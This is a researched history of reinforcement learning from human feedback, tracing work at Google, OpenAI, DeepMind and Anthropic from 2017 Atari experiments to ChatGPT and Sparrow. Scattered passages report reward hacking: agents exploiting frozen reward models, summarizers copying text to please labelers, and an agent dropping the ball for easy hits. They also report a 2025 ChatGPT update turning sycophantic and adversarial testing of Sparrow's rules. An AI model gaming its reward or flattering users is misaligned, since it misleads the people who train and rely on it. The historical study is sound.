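Google's LaMDA scores each candidate reply by tripling the probability that it is sensible, then adding the probabilities that it is specific and interesting. For example, a vague reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05 scores 3.10. A more detailed one with 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30 scores 3.65, so LaMDA uses it even though it is a little less likely to make sense.

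**Choosing training data.** The model also scored 2.5 million turns of conversation from its pretraining data. The team kept the best 800,000 and trained LaMDA further to imitate them. Hancock's team had failed with a similar approach that selected from their bot's own replies instead of existing conversations.

In a separate stage, workers checked the model's factual claims with a search tool and rewrote replies that needed correcting. LaMDA learned to imitate both the searches and the corrections. The table shows the percentage of replies that crowd workers judged to have each quality, for the largest model at each stage. The last row covers only replies that made factual claims.

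| Quality | Pretrained only | With ratings | With ratings and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Supported by known sources | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |

The pretrained model also selected each reply from 16 candidates, using its own probabilities and the length of the reply, so having several candidates does not alone explain the improvement. Thoppilan and colleagues tested the two uses of the ratings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

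Increasing the model's size did little to make up for a lack of feedback, especially on safety. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the pretrained model's safety score only from 84.8% to 88.0%, while the 2-billion-parameter model reached 93.8% after all the further training. Two months later, OpenAI similarly reported that labelers preferred its smallest InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3.

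LaMDA thus had three of the recipe's five parts: a model of human judgments, a pretrained language model and open-ended use. It did not use reinforcement learning or a KL penalty. The team wrote that its safety work could be understood, at a high level, as a process for AI value alignment. The paper cites WebGPT, a question-answering system that OpenAI had trained with human feedback in 2021, but not the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues.

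## OpenAI's path from GPT-2 to InstructGPT

After the LSTM prototype of 2017, OpenAI took two years to publish a language model trained on human preferences. Geoffrey Irving joined the company in mid-2017 and started a larger team in 2018 to apply RLHF to language. The team published its first results in September 2019, and by the end of 2022 OpenAI had used the team's method in ChatGPT.

The leadership changed several times. Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort to use the method in OpenAI's products, and that effort grew into a separate team. When Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, he was replaced by Jan Leike, who had been at DeepMind when they were co-authors in 2017.

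### Why the team chose language

Irving and Christiano both saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Irving's goal was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. Christiano's was amplification, in which a person works on a hard question with AI assistants that each handle part of it. Both methods require people and AI systems to exchange complicated ideas in ordinary language. Christiano had hoped to have a first version of amplification running on language models around the end of 2018.

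In their 2019 paper, written before OpenAI had a language product to sell, Ziegler and colleagues argued that the work mattered both for safety and for making models more capable. A model that only imitates human text does not learn to correct the mistakes it makes when continuing its own text, and training on ROUGE can make summaries worse.

### Cheerful sentences and copied summaries

The team used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters. The first two tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. Labelers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read four continuations of about a sentence each and picked the best. With four options, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

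$$P(\text{option } i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

If one continuation scores 1 and the others score 0, the formula gives it a 48% chance of being chosen.

Labelers preferred a model trained on about 5,000 such choices to the untuned one 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. Collecting 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. The team also trained a model to write text rated positive by a program that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

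When the researchers removed the KL penalty, which they had adopted from Jaques's work, the model produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". They also used a known result about the penalty to check their training. For a given reward $r$ and strictness $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes a dull continuation 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy writes the cheerful one 45% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the share rises to 86%. In a test where a program supplied the reward, the team's policy fell well short of this ideal after two million practice continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

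In an early example of such training going badly wrong, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

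Summarization proved harder. The team collected 60,000 judgments for each of two datasets, news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues called the resulting models "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit, and varied which ones they copied. For example, when a Reddit post began with a greeting, they rarely copied its opening.

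Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. This worried the researchers, because the labelers also slightly preferred summaries made by just copying the first three sentences to those from the trained models. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

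Labelers probably rewarded copying because the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, and because a labeler in a hurry can quickly check for copied sentences. The reward model learned the labelers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted. On Reddit summaries and happy continuations, labelers and researchers picked the same best option only about 40% of the time, much less often than the researchers agreed with one another.

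The team's method of collecting judgments made this harder to notice. Labelers judged the policy's latest output during training, which worked better for summaries than collecting all judgments beforehand. But by the time anyone identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers decided to collect judgments in batches in future, with time to check each one.

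Böhm and colleagues had published their reward model for summaries earlier the same month. Ziegler and colleagues called it "concurrent work" and described it as a more detailed study of news summaries, while their own project covered more tasks and used a large pretrained model as both policy and reward model.

### Closer work with labelers

The same group, led by Christiano and then called the Reflection team, published a follow-up paper by Stiennon and colleagues a year later. The researchers collected judgments in batches and worked much more closely with the labelers than before. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labelers regular feedback. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

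The models were also larger, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3. They had first learned to imitate human summaries. The team trained them only on Reddit posts, because copying the first few sentences of a news article works too well as a summary. It collected about 65,000 comparisons, which took labelers thousands of hours. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

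This time the models wrote real summaries. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but labelers preferred its summaries about 65% of the time even after a correction for length. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long.

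The human summaries were a weak standard for comparison. They were one or two sentences that Reddit users had added to their own posts, and labelers gave them the top mark only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger model's summaries. The comparison with imitation is also incomplete, because the team could not afford to have labelers write an equally expensive set of good summaries for a model to imitate. Some of the benefit may have come from better human data rather than from reinforcement learning.

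The reward model had learned to reward more than copying. Given a human summary and a version with the people's roles reversed, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Böhm's system had made this kind of role-reversal mistake with the two boxers. But the reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

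### What happens when training goes too far

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the policy's summaries got worse. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time to let the policy drift further from the starting model. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

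The summaries improved with a little training but got worse with more, even as the reward model predicted that they were still improving. With the most training, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. As in the Pong experiment of 2017, the policy had moved away from the examples that the reward model learned from.

Overoptimization also affects metrics that are not learned, such as ROUGE. The team used best-of-n sampling to select summaries by ROUGE and by the reward models, with increasing numbers of candidates. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality. A company could therefore use the reward model as long as it limited the training and had people keep checking the results.

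### From summaries to a product

In 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to the model. Long Ouyang recalled in an Arize interview, *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, that members of the team thought of applying their method to GPT-3 as soon as the API was public. Ryan Lowe said in the same interview that Christiano wrote the original proposal.

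The team's leader gave both safety and business reasons for this work in a recruiting post, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. He argued that success would directly reduce existential risk from AI, and that GPT-3's misalignment also mattered to "OpenAI's bottom line", because customers would rather have a model that tried to help them than one that predicted web text. Ouyang described the priorities a little differently, saying the team wanted models to be more in line with people's wishes and that better models were sometimes a side effect.

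OpenAI continued its more ambitious safety research alongside its product work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels by summarizing short sections, then summarizing the summaries, until it had one for the entire book. Labelers could judge each step quickly without having read the novel. The results matched human summaries for only about 5% of books, but the method let people supervise a task too long for them to check directly, as Christiano had wanted from amplification.

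To build the product, the team first needed suitable requests. Customers rarely typed plain instructions into GPT-3 because it did not follow them well, so labelers wrote the first ones, basing some on plans that companies had described when they applied for access. In January 2021, OpenAI released a test version trained only on labelers' example answers, and people began giving it instructions on a public test page. Those requests became most of the data for the next round, so the research now depended on having a product whose customers could supply realistic requests.

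### How the team trained InstructGPT

The three stages that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022 followed the recipe for summaries closely, but covered almost any request.

| Stage | Prompts | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | An example answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of several answers to each |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

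The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger reward models was sometimes unstable. Training the final InstructGPT model took about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but still very little compared with pretraining.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some academic tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that companies would reject a safer model if it was less capable. Strengthening the KL penalty did not solve the problem. Instead, they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, so that the policy tried to maximize

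$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty, where $\rho$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second part rewards the policy for continuing to predict the original training text well, where $z$ is a piece of that text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this part. The change recovered much of the lost performance with little effect on labelers' preferences, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests.

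The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI chose them partly for their ability to recognize sensitive or harmful text. During training, the labelers put helpfulness first when a user asked for something harmful, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. To save money, the team usually had only one person judge each set of answers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the result reflected the preferences of these labelers, the researchers who instructed them and OpenAI's customers, rather than human values in general.

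### How much came from supervised fine-tuning

The importance of RLHF depends partly on how much of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size. FLAN and T0 are the two collections of academic tasks mentioned earlier.

| InstructGPT compared with | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
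|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labelers' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on T0 | 79% |

The 71% and 73% are within each other's margins of error, although supervised fine-tuning did better than prompting in the paper's wider set of evaluations. The later stages made a large difference, since the resulting model won 73% of comparisons.

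However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT also benefited from rankings on 33,000 prompts that the supervised model never learned from directly. Ouyang and colleagues did not test having labelers spend the same hours writing more example answers. They also did not test training the model to imitate the answers labelers ranked highest, which they listed among the methods still to try.

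In the best-known InstructGPT result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to the full GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. This shows that training on human data of some kind improved responses more, in the labelers' judgment, than a hundredfold increase in size, but it also leaves largely unclear whether the data had to go through a reward model.

In the Arize interview, Lowe said that supervised fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour drastically, while RLHF is better for finer adjustments. If a model writes terrible summaries, ranking them is not very useful, and it is better to show it some good ones. Ouyang added that the team sometimes skipped the supervised stage when a model already gave acceptable answers with a few examples in its prompt. More recently, RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* said that supervised training in a single domain can take as few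 as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, which is within reach of a small company or a university group.

InstructGPT had faults that came from both the human data and the method. On tasks such as summarization, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also accepted false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It hedged when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, probably because OpenAI had told labelers to reward humility. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be offensive. Ouyang and colleagues thought that following such instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation.

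### What customers actually used

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022. In the announcement, it explained RLHF at length and described the release as the first time its alignment research had gone into its product. It added in a footnote that the models on sale used a "slightly different" training method.

Later in 2022, OpenAI published a list of its models and their training methods. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the list showed that text-davinci-002, which many people had assumed was trained with RLHF, was trained with a method called FeedME. This was supervised fine-tuning on labelers' example answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The list gave the same method for the earlier text-davinci-001. Only text-davinci-003, released in late 2022, had gone through reinforcement learning with PPO.

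People disagree about whether OpenAI was misleading. In a forum discussion titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one writer called it a clear case of lying. Another replied that OpenAI had not explicitly claimed the models were the same, but that its documentation made the mistake easy and the company did little to correct it. The footnote supports the second view, though "slightly different" understates the difference, since the method did not use reinforcement learning.

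For much of 2022, OpenAI sold instruction-following models trained using human ratings only to choose which outputs to imitate. FeedME is preference-based fine-tuning in the broad sense, but it lacks the second part of the five-part recipe. Christiano later judged that the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was real but modest. If he was right, a company without RLHF could have sold a fairly similar product.

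### ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT in November 2022 and stated that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. It started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Human trainers first wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue. The trainers then talked to the chatbot and ranked alternative versions of its replies, and OpenAI used the rankings for several rounds of RLHF.

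The announcement also acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy. OpenAI attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers and to over-optimization, citing the 2020 summarization paper, whose reward model had already shown a bias towards length.

The list of contributors began with John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper, and included Ouyang, Lowe and Leike. By this point the work extended well beyond the original safety team. That team's plans still focused on supervising stronger systems. In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* had set the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems, with human feedback as one part of the plan.

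OpenAI did not provide a comparison of ChatGPT's training stages like the one for InstructGPT, so there is no direct measure of how much RLHF contributed. ChatGPT's popularity is a poor guide to that contribution. Lowe told Arize that the underlying GPT-3.5 had been available for much of 2022 and became popular only when people could use it for free as an assistant.

Developers kept InstructGPT's basic sequence for about two years before changing it substantially. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how open projects moved in 2024 to direct preference optimization, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning the main part of the process with its R1 model. Supervised fine-tuning has lasted longer as a first step. After a 2025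 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quoted OpenAI's account of how it updated the chatbot's model, a process that still began with supervised fine-tuning.

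## DeepMind's path from Atari to Sparrow

After their joint 2017 paper, DeepMind kept working on video games while OpenAI turned to language. DeepMind's GopherCite, which learned from people's preferences between written answers, appeared in March 2022, two and a half years after OpenAI's first such language model. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, helped supervise the GopherCite project.

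### Demonstrations for harder games

People can only compare what the agent does. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so an agent that starts by moving at random never produces a clip worth preferring. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed both problems by adding recordings of an expert game tester playing each game three to nine times. It was another joint project with OpenAI, where co-authors Irving and Dario Amodei still worked.

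The policy first learned to imitate the recordings. It then practised with a reward model that learned from comparisons of short clips, as in 2017, while new comparisons continued to arrive. Throughout, training pushed the policy to value the expert's action at least one point above any other. If it valued the expert's action at 2.0 and another at 1.5, training widened the gap. In some experiments, the system also produced comparisons without human help by pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

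The team tried nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. As in 2017, a program with access to the game's score made most of the comparisons. The table gives average scores for seven of the games, from runs with the full number of automatic comparisons.

| Game | Expert | Agent trained on comparisons and recordings | Agent trained on the game's score and recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
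| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

About 1,000 comparisons were enough for agents to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Without the recordings, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, although they hurt performance in Enduro, which the expert played badly. Ibarz and colleagues called the results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, but the human player used for comparison usually lost at Pong.

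The team also ran experiments in which contractors made the comparisons. Agents trained on the contractors' comparisons did better than those trained on the program's only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the contractors were teaching a different goal. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

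### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly, even though it had already been trained on the game. Their predicted reward kept rising while their real scores collapsed.

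The team found lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. When comparisons continued during training, people or the program could mark the bad behaviour as worse soon after it became common. This finding supports the explanation of the endless Pong rallies in 2017. OpenAI encountered the same problem in its 2020 work on summaries.

Academics saw the two Atari papers as a continuation of their own field. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) described them as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning. Peter Stone, who had developed TAMER with Knox, co-wrote the survey.

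### An agenda for harder tasks

In November 2018, the same month as the second Atari paper, DeepMind researchers Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a longer-term plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend. They proposed reward modeling, a general version of the 2017 method that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

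The plan depends on two assumptions: that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but the researchers argued that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

Even judging can be too hard for an unaided person, for example when the result is a novel, a change to a company's computer network or a new gene in an ecosystem. For such cases they proposed recursive reward modeling:

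1. Train a first agent, by ordinary reward modeling, on a task that people can judge.
2. Use that agent to help people judge a second agent's work on a harder task.
3. Use the second agent to help judge a third, and so on.

Without help, a user training an agent to write a fantasy novel would have to read every draft. AI assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant to do it by judging its work directly.

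Leike and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, which they took from Irving's work on debate. Ordinary reward modeling resembles solving a problem of the form

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

where the agent looks for a solution $x$ and the user checks whether it satisfies the test $\varphi$. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. With one assistant, the problem becomes

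$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x,y)$$

where the agent proposes $x$, the assistant responds with $y$, and the user judges with both in view. Each further assistant adds another layer, and most statements that mathematicians care about have this form with a limited number of layers. The analogy assumes a user who always checks correctly, which the contractors in the Atari experiments did not.

The researchers did not know whether a small mistake by one agent would cause larger ones in the next, or whether later training would correct it. If the user forgot to have an assistant check some aspect of the work, the next agent might do anything with that aspect. The researchers called the exploitation of reward models possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

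They also wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. OpenAI's researchers had the same concern in 2022 about InstructGPT's "alignment tax".

The plan was close to OpenAI's thinking. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as a form of Christiano's amplification. They also listed Kreutzer's academic experiments on translation alongside the 2017 Atari paper as examples of learning from preferences.

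### Leike and Irving change laboratories

Two of the main researchers then switched labs. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind after OpenAI's 2019 language paper, and Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he took over Christiano's team at the start of 2021.

At DeepMind, Irving supervised GopherCite with Nat McAleese, and later Sparrow with McAleese and Lisa Anne Hendricks. He had led OpenAI's first attempt to train language models on preferences, so DeepMind did not have to rely on OpenAI's publications to learn how.

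### GopherCite

On 8 December 2021, DeepMind announced Gopher, a strong language model with 280 billion parameters (DeepMind, 2021). Three months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a version of Gopher that answers a question and backs the answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Users and the people who judge answers for training can use the quotation to check the answer without doing any research.

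The team sent each question to Google Search and gave the model the pages it returned. Because no suitable collection of example answers existed, the researchers showed Gopher a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidates. Contractors picked out the good ones, and the team used about 5,000 of these for supervised fine-tuning. Menick and colleagues noted that this shortcut had only recently become possible because language models had become more capable.

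Contractors also compared pairs of answers and judged whether each was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The team kept only contractors who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of test comparisons. It trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 rated pairs. For reinforcement learning, it used advantage actor-critic, the algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments, with a KL penalty.

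GopherCite's best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. Reference answers written by people reached 83.5% on the first set. GopherCite could also answer "I don't know" when the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, it reached about 90% and 80% on the rest.

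Reinforcement learning contributed less to these results than best-of-n sampling did. The table shows the share of plausible and supported answers, with margins of error of six to eight percentage points.

| Version | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
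| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanation) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning added about ten points when the model gave a single answer. Choosing the best of 64 answers from the supervised model added 20 to 30. Using both methods helped with explanations but seemed to hurt on factual questions, although the difference on factual questions is within the margins of error. Menick and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning had made the model's answers more alike, leaving less variety to choose from. They had also used more explanation questions than factual ones in the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI's WebGPT team had likewise found that reinforcement learning lost its advantage once the system could choose among many answers.

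Best-of-n sampling, however, takes a lot of computation in use, because the model has to write 64 answers for every one it shows. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none afterwards. A company with millions of users might prefer reinforcement learning even if its answers were slightly worse.

GopherCite could support an answer with a quotation and still be wrong. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, people rated 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative.

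In the GopherCite paper, Menick and colleagues wrote that their approach followed the 2017 paper and OpenAI's language papers of 2019 and 2020. They cited both Jaques's work and OpenAI's for the KL penalty. They noted that researchers had been developing reinforcement learning from human preferences for over a decade, and cited Akrour and Wirth. GopherCite appeared in the same month as the InstructGPT paper, but by then OpenAI had been selling InstructGPT models as its default for two months.

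### Sparrow's rules

In September 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues extended the method to conversation in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Their chatbot, Sparrow, used Chinchilla, a newer DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Sparrow answered questions and follow-ups, and decided whether to search the web for evidence.

The team collected two kinds of human data. In the first task, people chose the best of several possible replies, which gave 49,861 new comparisons, and the team added 23,412 from GopherCite. In the second task, people saw one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" or a ban on pretending to have a body. They tried to make the chatbot break the rule, then judged whether it had. This produced 14,576 conversations.

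The researchers used specific rules because people find them easier to apply. When two people judged whether a conversation had broken any specific rule about harm, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53, compared with 0.37 when they judged whether it was harmful in general. Training a model on specific rules also made better use of the data. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, this model identified the riskier one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones.

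One reward model learned people's preferences, and another estimated the chance that Sparrow had followed each rule. To choose among eight replies, four of them based on search results, Sparrow used

$$R = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $r$ is a reply's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the estimated chance that the reply follows rule $i$. Suppose there are only two rules. A reply one point better than average, with chances of 0.9 and 0.4, gets 0.73 × 0.60 = 0.44. An average reply with a 0.95 chance of following each rule gets 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.48 and wins. With 23 rules, a single likely violation matters much less. If a reply has a 10% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the rest, its score falls by only about a tenth.

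For reinforcement learning, the team added the preference score to the average rule score, then subtracted a small length penalty and a KL penalty. In training, Sparrow continued conversations with people, answered hostile questions written by another language model, and generated dialogues with itself. Training on preferences alone made its replies more popular with people but led to more rule violations. Adding the rule scores and the hostile questions reduced the violations.

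### What the training achieved

People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The original chatbot, Chinchilla with a sample conversation in its prompt, broke the rules about three times as often, according to a DeepMind statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022). The training did not make Sparrow better at following the rules on stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. This was partly because the team had limited how much distressing material people had to work with, and so had less data on some of these rules.

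When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual claim, people found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. The table compares this rate with those of other versions, and the margins of error are about two to four points.

| Version | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Prompt only, one reply | 70% |
| Prompt only, best of 8 | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one reply | 57% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 8 | 76% |
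| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 | 78% |

By this measure, reinforcement learning added only two points to best-of-8 sampling, within the margins of error. The chatbot also offered evidence in 70% to 91% of the cases where people thought it necessary, depending on the version, so the versions were not judged on exactly the same replies. Glaese and colleagues had a stronger case on their two main measures, how often people preferred a reply and how often the chatbot broke a rule. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-8 sampling gave the best results on both.

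Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow's answers more stereotyped on a test with ambiguous questions about people from different groups. Its bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means always stereotyped. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often. The rules did not prevent this increase, which could happen without any single reply breaking the rule against stereotypes.

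Sparrow had all five parts of the recipe, although the team limited its open-ended use to information-seeking conversations. It came six months after the InstructGPT paper and two months before ChatGPT. Glaese and colleagues used the same form of preference model as OpenAI's 2019 paper and, as in the 2020 summarization paper, repeatedly collected judgments on improved models. They also adapted the AI company Anthropic's goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, replacing "honest" with "correct".

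The Sparrow researchers chose dialogue partly for the reason behind the 2018 agenda. They wanted experience using dialogue to supervise AI, since a person judging difficult work may need to ask an assistant questions or hear two systems argue.

### Why DeepMind did not release Sparrow

DeepMind (2022) announced Sparrow on 22 September 2022 and called it "a research model and proof of concept". Irving told VentureBeat that Sparrow was not ready for release (*Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*). Glaese and colleagues wrote that their rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use and that anyone looking for false answers could easily find them.

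ChatGPT changed DeepMind's plans more than its stated view of the risks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that Google and DeepMind knew such systems well but had not released theirs for testing, and that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him. According to The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*, he also said that Sparrow might go into a private beta in 2023, but he still urged caution about powerful technology. In March 2023, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* still said a wider release was planned for that year.

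Google similarly cited mainly security concerns for not turning its own chatbots into products, according to The Decoder's *Google may use DeepMind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor*, which suggested that other reasons might have played a part. Safety concerns do not fully explain the difference from OpenAI, which released ChatGPT even though it also gave false answers. By late 2022, DeepMind could train a chatbot with RLHF, but it was less willing than OpenAI to release one with known faults to the public.

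## Anthropic's path from its founding to Claude

Like DeepMind, Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 that it chose not to release. Its founders included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2017 paper. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Amodei and six other senior staff left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded the company in early 2021. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them.

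Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the founders believed larger models would keep getting better and that size alone would not give them good values. Ben Mann, another founder, said in an interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025) that safety had not seemed to be OpenAI's top priority.

### The founders on RLHF and larger models

The founders have described RLHF as one reason they built larger language models at OpenAI. In a conversation among them, transcribed in heuristi.ca's *Building Anthropic*, Amodei said earlier models had not been smart enough for RLHF. Another founder added that the safety team Amodei had started worked on scaling partly because forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously.

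Amodei gave a similar account in 2025, apparently in the July podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. According to The Decoder, he said that he and his future co-founders had developed RLHF to control AI models better, and that GPT-2 and GPT-3 began as a by-product of this safety research because the technique had not worked on the smaller GPT-1.

This fits the failure of Christiano's 2017 prototype, which used even weaker language models. But the founders were speaking years later, about a company that presents safety and progress as closely linked. They also developed RLHF with Christiano, Leike and Irving, who did much of the work and were not among Anthropic's founders.

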